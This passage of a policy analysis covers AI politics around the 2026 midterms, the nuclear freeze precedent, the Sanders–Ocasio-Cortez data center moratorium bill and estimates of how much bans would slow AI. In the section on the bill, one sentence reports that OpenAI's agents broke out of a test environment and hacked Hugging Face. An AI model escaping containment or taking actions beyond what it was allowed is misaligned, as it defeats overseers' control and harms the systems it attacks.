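The surge had little visible effect on voters. Hardly anyone in Pew's July survey named AI unprompted as the subject candidates should talk about, and hardly anyone told Cygnal after the election that AI had driven their vote. The two surveys asked questions too different for a comparison to detect a small change, but an effect large enough to reshape the election would have appeared in Cygnal's results.

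VandeHei and Allen reported in September that AI companies most feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. In many places, both parties moved to slow or stop data centers, but not the training of advanced models. Even the super PACs that wanted stronger AI safeguards mostly ran ads about other subjects.

Interest lasted much longer among officials and AI companies. Nearly three months after Coxon's post, Burnham was preparing an international agreement and campaigners were attacking Anthropic's safety record. But this interest had led to more announcements than legislation. Heck had asked for a national testing law on September 12, and at the end of November Amodei was still offering what he called an "early outline" of one.

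Kingdon's theory suggests why. In 2023, campaigners had officials' attention but few developed proposals. By autumn 2026 they had several, including Hawley's federal testing bill and state laws already in force, and the hacks had made the problem easier to recognize. But the politics were still unfavorable, because the president opposed strong regulation, could veto a bill, and faced little pressure from voters to sign one.

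### Have officials moved ahead of voters?

Most senior congressional staffers had not expected AI to be a leading issue for midterm voters, and they were right. Yet by September senators were calling urgently for new rules, seemingly in response to the hacks and insiders' warnings more than to demand from voters. The motivation is clearer for Burnham, whose office said that his warning came from conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies.

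Some officials now give the danger a higher priority than voters do, but the federal government has done less about it than the public would accept. Large majorities told Quinnipiac that they wanted companies to slow down or stop and to meet independent safety standards, while the government had obtained a voluntary one-page accord.

This arrangement is fragile because an official who loses interest in extinction risk will probably lose very few votes, whereas one who loses interest in data centers may lose an election, as several council members in Festus, Missouri, found. In Downs's cycle, attention declines as the costs become clearer, and the new task force and Cabinet committee may be what remains of it. However, another serious incident could renew the alarm. Downs was also writing about problems that stay much the same, while AI is becoming more capable every month.

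### The nuclear freeze movement

A threat to humanity's survival can produce a mass movement, as the threat of nuclear war did in the early 1980s. In 1980, the defense researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982, as many as a million people gathered in New York to demand disarmament. Later that year, voters in nine states approved measures supporting a freeze, and only Arizona's voters rejected one. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983.

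Most of these people had never experienced nuclear war, but they knew it was possible. The United States had dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and survivors and photographs showed what had happened. Nobody had to accept an argument to believe that the weapons worked. The closest equivalent for AI is a series of hacks in which nobody was hurt.

Films also helped people picture the danger. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on ordinary towns in Kansas and Missouri. Unlike the best-known films about AI, it had no hero who could save the towns. The film didn't start the movement, though, because the largest protest and the state votes came before it.

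The freeze was also a simple demand. Both countries would stop where they were, which people could understand without knowing one missile from another, and America would not have to disarm alone. "Pause AI" and Sanders's ban on superintelligence are just as short, but people who fear AI disagree about them. Lifland wants a pause, Amodei rejects one, and Forlini complained that Coxon had not told people what to do. Satellites could also count missile silos, but a photograph of a data center does not show what its computers are training.

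Nuclear weapons were also harder to justify to the public than AI is, because they offered ordinary people no everyday benefits, while more than a billion people now use AI.

Nuclear freeze campaigners had no more formal power over missiles than a town has over an AI company, but they used local politics. In March 1982, more than 150 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. The votes had no legal effect, but they gave people a way to take part and journalists a number to report. AI campaigners could also ask towns to vote on advisory resolutions, so the lack of a local decision about extinction risk is a smaller obstacle than it appears.

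An earlier wave of nuclear protest had ended less encouragingly. In the late 1950s, Americans worried about radioactive fallout from weapons tests getting into children's milk. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. This removed the part of the danger that reached people's food, but the three countries kept testing underground and their arsenals kept growing. Public interest collapsed anyway, as the historian Paul Boyer described in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984).

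The freeze movement faded too. Ronald Reagan had suggested that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement, and he won 49 states in the 1984 presidential election. Three years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. Historians still disagree about how much the protesters contributed to the treaty.

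## Should people worried about extinction join the fight against data centers?

The campaign against data centers has local groups in almost every state and a record of winning votes, both of which the campaign against extinction risk lacks. Some people who fear extinction want to join the fight against data centers, hoping to slow the development of more powerful models. Others expect that fight to do little to reduce the danger, or even to increase it. The dispute is mainly about a bill in Congress that would stop data center construction nationwide, and most arguments on both sides are untested predictions.

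### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the bill on March 25, 2026. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI".

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would bar companies from starting, continuing or upgrading an AI data center. The term covers any site where a company develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that either can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single cabinet or uses liquid cooling. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* objects that many ordinary business and cloud data centers have these features.

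Building could resume only after Congress passed laws that expressly ended the moratorium and met three sets of conditions:

- The federal government would review AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity".
- Workers would share in the economic gains from AI, and new policies would prevent it from displacing them.
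- New data centers would not raise household bills or harm the environment. They would get no subsidies, create union jobs and need the consent of affected communities.

The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws.

The review of AI products matters most for extinction risk, but it could miss a dangerous model that a company trains and uses internally without releasing it. OpenAI's agents were still in a test environment when they broke out and hacked Hugging Face, so a check before release might have come too late. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* adds that the bill never defines "safe" or "effective" and does not discuss how to reach an international treaty.

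The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee in March, and an identical House bill went to two committees in June, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, wrote that the proposal had virtually no chance of becoming law. Democrats then won both chambers in November, and on November 17 several current and incoming House members urged Congress to pass the moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January. President Trump, who wants more data centers, could veto the bill if it passed.

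### The case for joining

AI companies use computing power for their largest training runs and for the experiments that lead to better training methods, so a shortage would slow both. Computing power is also easier to regulate than research, because a company can't easily hide a building that uses as much electricity as a city. Masley, who argues against joining the campaign, still considers it lucky that the leading models require a small number of enormous sites.

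Delay is also expensive for companies, which gives opponents some bargaining power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. That is 500 times the largest fine for a first violation of SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk. A company facing such a loss might accept stricter safety rules in return for permission to build, although no company has yet made that trade.

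The movement is also large and growing. In December 2025, about 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a moratorium. E&E News' *Lawmakers oppose greens' call for data center moratorium* noted that most of them were among the most progressive environmental groups. By June, more than 520 organizations had signed a similar letter, including Americans for Financial Reform, which is not an environmental group, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

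Transformer reluctantly makes the political case for joining. It argues that taking advantage of popular anger may be the only way for people worried about extinction to get a hearing, because relying on experts to design strong rules is "optimistic, if not naive". SB 53 partly supports this argument. It passed without a mass movement, but it was much weaker than the earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

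One reader replied to Transformer that the movement's main demands, cheap electricity and secure jobs, don't conflict with reducing extinction risk. The reader suggested that safety advocates should support those demands to earn trust. The reader also thought Sanders could bring the two sides together because nobody suspects him of promoting AI companies.

### How much would a ban slow AI?

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that a one-year ban in one state would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley reports this estimate without the full calculation and mentions only one assumption, that companies build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. The table shows one set of further assumptions that gives a similar result, and applies the same method to a national ban.

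| | One average state | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the year's new US capacity blocked | 1/50 | All |
| Importance of that capacity for developing models, compared with the US average | 1/10 | Average |
| Share of AI progress that depends on new computing power | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Delay | 9 hours | 6 months |

If companies add capacity at a steady rate, losing a fiftieth of a year's additions delays them by a fiftieth of a year, or 175 hours. The second row cuts this to 17.5 hours because companies train their most advanced models at only a few sites and, to Masley's knowledge, no local refusal has affected one of them. The third row halves that delay, assuming that half of progress comes from better methods rather than added capacity.

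These numbers are illustrative, and the one-tenth is little more than a guess. New York's moratorium is a rough check on the first row. The state's grid operator was reviewing 24 proposals, according to Gadget Review's *New York Bans New Data Centers For One Year*, while developers had more than 1,000 pending across the country. New York therefore has close to an average state's number of proposed projects. A ban in a state with a fifth of the country's new capacity would cause a delay of nearly four days.

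In this calculation, a national ban delays progress 500 times as long as a ban in one state, even though there are only 50 states, because it also stops construction at the sites where companies train their leading models. Adding up individual states may therefore underestimate the effect of a movement that keeps spreading. Bans in thirty average states, at nine hours each, would delay progress by 11 days, but by then developers would have fewer places to go, and some of the bans would probably affect training sites.

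The six-month estimate for a one-year national ban may be too high. A company that used 10% of its computing power to train its next model could still use five times as much by raising the share to 50% and leaving less for its customers. Masley similarly argues that restrictions mostly make AI slower and more expensive for the public while the most advanced models keep improving.

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill has no one-year limit, and would also stop companies from upgrading their existing data centers. If it lasted three years, the same arithmetic would give a delay of 18 months. That is still much less than the many years Lifland thinks people would need to make superintelligence safe, and the delay would help only if researchers and governments used the time well.

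### Would the data centers move elsewhere?

The calculation assumes that developers don't build the blocked projects somewhere else. If they built four-fifths of them in other states without losing time, the one-state delay would fall to less than two hours. Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* predicts that construction will move to other states: "if one state doesn’t build data centers, another will."

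After opposition in Memphis, a developer moved a project across the state line, where the same people would still breathe its pollution, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. AI Now, a research group critical of the technology industry, treats the move as a reason for a national moratorium, while opponents of moratoriums treat such moves as proof that local bans are useless. They could both be right, but one case does not show how often developers move. To find out, researchers would have to follow many refused projects and record what the developers built afterward.

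Estimates of how much capacity the movement has blocked don't settle this either. The blog Live in the Future reports that Bernstein Research counted 38 gigawatts frozen by opposition across North America, which the blog says is 2.5 times the capacity of all operating American data centers. That comparison is wrong, because US data centers drew an average of 22 gigawatts in 2024, more than the 15 the blog gives as their total capacity. Some of the frozen projects might never have opened anyway. Schneier and Sanders observe that opponents win most often against early, speculative proposals, while well-funded projects near construction tend to survive.

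A national ban would keep companies from moving data centers to other states, but it would encourage them to build abroad. Carnegie found that how quickly a data center can get power matters more to its returns than energy costs or taxes, so a company facing an indefinite delay in the United States would have a strong reason to build in a country where it could get power soon. Some people who fear extinction oppose the campaign mainly because they expect it to push AI chips to places such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where American voters and regulators would have less influence.

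The bill's export ban is meant to prevent this. Masley, who expects little from local or state bans, concedes that a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy. But the controls would not affect chips that other countries make for themselves. By spring 2026, Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI chips, according to Transformer. The ban would also apply to America's allies unless they passed comparable laws. It could hold back American companies considerably but could not replace an agreement with China.

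### Would moratoriums replace rules on AI models?

Masley worries that politicians could support a moratorium, take credit for acting on AI, and then ignore the models. Masley thinks voters already tend to see a candidate who would ban data centers as tougher on AI companies than one who would regulate dangerous models. Turner Lee and West raise a similar concern about holding companies accountable in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

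Some proposed data center moratoriums would not restrict AI models. According to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), Raphael Warnock, a Democratic senator from Georgia, wants a statewide moratorium with exemptions for projects that don't raise bills, cause pollution, or involve secrecy agreements and special deals for developers. A company could meet these conditions and still train any model it liked. Frank Pallone, a senior House Democrat, supports a national moratorium until data centers no longer harm "our nation’s air, water, and power bills", according to the Office of Rep. Pallone.

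The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill makes federal review of AI products a condition for resuming data center construction, but Congress could still end the moratorium without that review by passing a new law that dealt only with electricity costs. Such a law might satisfy most members if they had supported the moratorium because of those costs.

So far, though, several of the politicians most active against data centers have also proposed rules for AI models, either before or afterward. In September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed banning superintelligence and halting work on advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules, according to Common Dreams. Josh Hawley introduced a federal testing bill more than a year before he called for a data center moratorium in November 2026. New York has both a moratorium and a law on catastrophic risk. These examples count against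 Masley's prediction, but they involve unusually committed politicians. The prediction is more plausible for legislators who would rather deal with AI in a single vote.

Voters don't seem to think a moratorium is enough either. More than two-thirds of the likely voters in a Data for Progress poll supported the Sanders and Casar proposal, Common Dreams reported. Data for Progress is a progressive firm, and people may not feel strongly about a proposal they support when a pollster asks, but the result suggests that campaigners could ask directly for limits on advanced AI without presenting them as part of a fight over data center construction.

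### What has happened when the two sides worked together

Transformer calls people worried about extinction "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. It quotes the writer Anton Leicht, who argues that environmental and labor groups have larger lobbies and memberships, so they will get their way when the partners' aims conflict.

The way supporters present the moratorium bill fits this description. Sanders talked about extinction at length when he announced it. Ocasio-Cortez called AI an "existential harm" to society, but her examples were government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. Her office's summary of the bill's conditions, in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), refers to "long-term economic and social stability" where the Senate text has "the future of humanity". A letter that Food & Water Watch wrote for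 supporters to send to Congress is about water, energy bills, climate change and disruption to communities, with nothing about extinction.

In autumn 2026, some of the larger partners moved closer to the safety advocates. *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026), written on behalf of Food & Water Watch, called for limits on the technology itself, citing threats to the economy, democracy and the planet. *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), published by the environmental site Resilience, proposed a "Limits to AI Act". Common Dreams reported that Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan who in July had proposed a federal agency to oversee AI, said after Jacob Coxon's warning that this did not go far enough.

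These changes are the best evidence that opponents of data centers can come to support limits on advanced AI. They don't show that joining the campaign wins that support, because all three came after the September warnings, which may have persuaded the same people without any alliance.

Safety advocates have also clashed with progressives in primaries in North Carolina and California, Transformer reports. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development". The reader who recommended an alliance said that progressives would distrust Anthropic forever for helping to defeat Nida Allam, a progressive in North Carolina, and that some had become less enthusiastic about Alex Bores once Anthropic began funding him. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that safety-minded candidates could lose allies because of the money spent to help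 them.

Some progressives reject the extinction warning itself. A week after Coxon's post, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they were spending so much money, and argued that the government could use existing laws.

Safety advocates have also built a broad coalition without campaigning against data centers. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. The statement had more than 50,000 signers when the Center for AI Safety described them as a bipartisan coalition. But signing a statement takes much less effort than attending hearings for months, and nobody has shown that these signers would do the kind of work that groups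 fighting data centers do.

An alliance could also damage the credibility of safety advocates. Some popular claims about data centers and water are false, and Masley fears that people who notice the errors will assume the case for extinction risk is just as weak. Safety groups can avoid this by opposing data centers without repeating bad figures, and Masley knows of no safety group that uses them. But the public may not distinguish safety groups from allies who do.

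### Could the issue become partisan?

Local opposition to data centers crosses party lines. In July, 74% of Pennsylvania voters told Quinnipiac that they opposed an AI data center in their community, and Republicans, Democrats and independents agreed, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). In August, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered regulators to freeze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until the state completed an audit.

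The national moratorium has had much narrower support. All nine cosponsors announced with the House bill were Democrats. Newsweek describes Hawley as a leading Republican critic of data centers, and his call for a moratorium came after heavy Republican losses. Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas, said he would "certainly support" local moratoriums, which is not the same as supporting a national one. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a coalition that wants companies to be accountable is different from one prepared to stop construction nationally.

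Agreement about a problem has not always produced a law, either. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, proposed making technology companies pay for the power generation and infrastructure their data centers need. Trump said he would have signed the bill, but the Senate blocked it.

If the moratorium became a Democratic cause, Republicans who worry about extinction might find it harder to support safety rules from the same campaigners. Democrats are already more worried about extinction, and Trump has attacked the two causes together. But no study has tested whether linking the issues makes Republicans less willing to support rules on AI models. An experiment could test this by describing the same safety law to two groups and telling only one that it was part of a data center moratorium.

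### Using data centers as a starting point

Schneier and Sanders applaud the opposition to data centers but think it should lead to something larger. They suspect AI companies are content to fight over data centers, because the companies can withstand losing many proposals and would rather not discuss how AI should be used in medicine, teaching or law. Demand for large data centers could also fall if smaller models that run on people's own devices improve. A movement organized only against their construction would then lose its main target while AI continued to spread.

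Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) similarly argues that moratoriums are a tempting shortcut and that the real task is to build democratic oversight of AI development.

People worried about extinction could support some of what Schneier and Sanders want instead, such as state regulation and a tax on AI computing. A tax that covered training as well as everyday use would make larger models more expensive to develop, and a federal tax would apply wherever in the country a company built its data centers. But companies with enough money could pay the tax and still train a dangerous model.

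Schneier and Sanders also recommend "Public AI", which governments or other public bodies would develop and control for public benefit. This would address their main concern, the concentration of wealth and power in a few companies. It would not by itself reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because a public agency could also build a system it could not stop.
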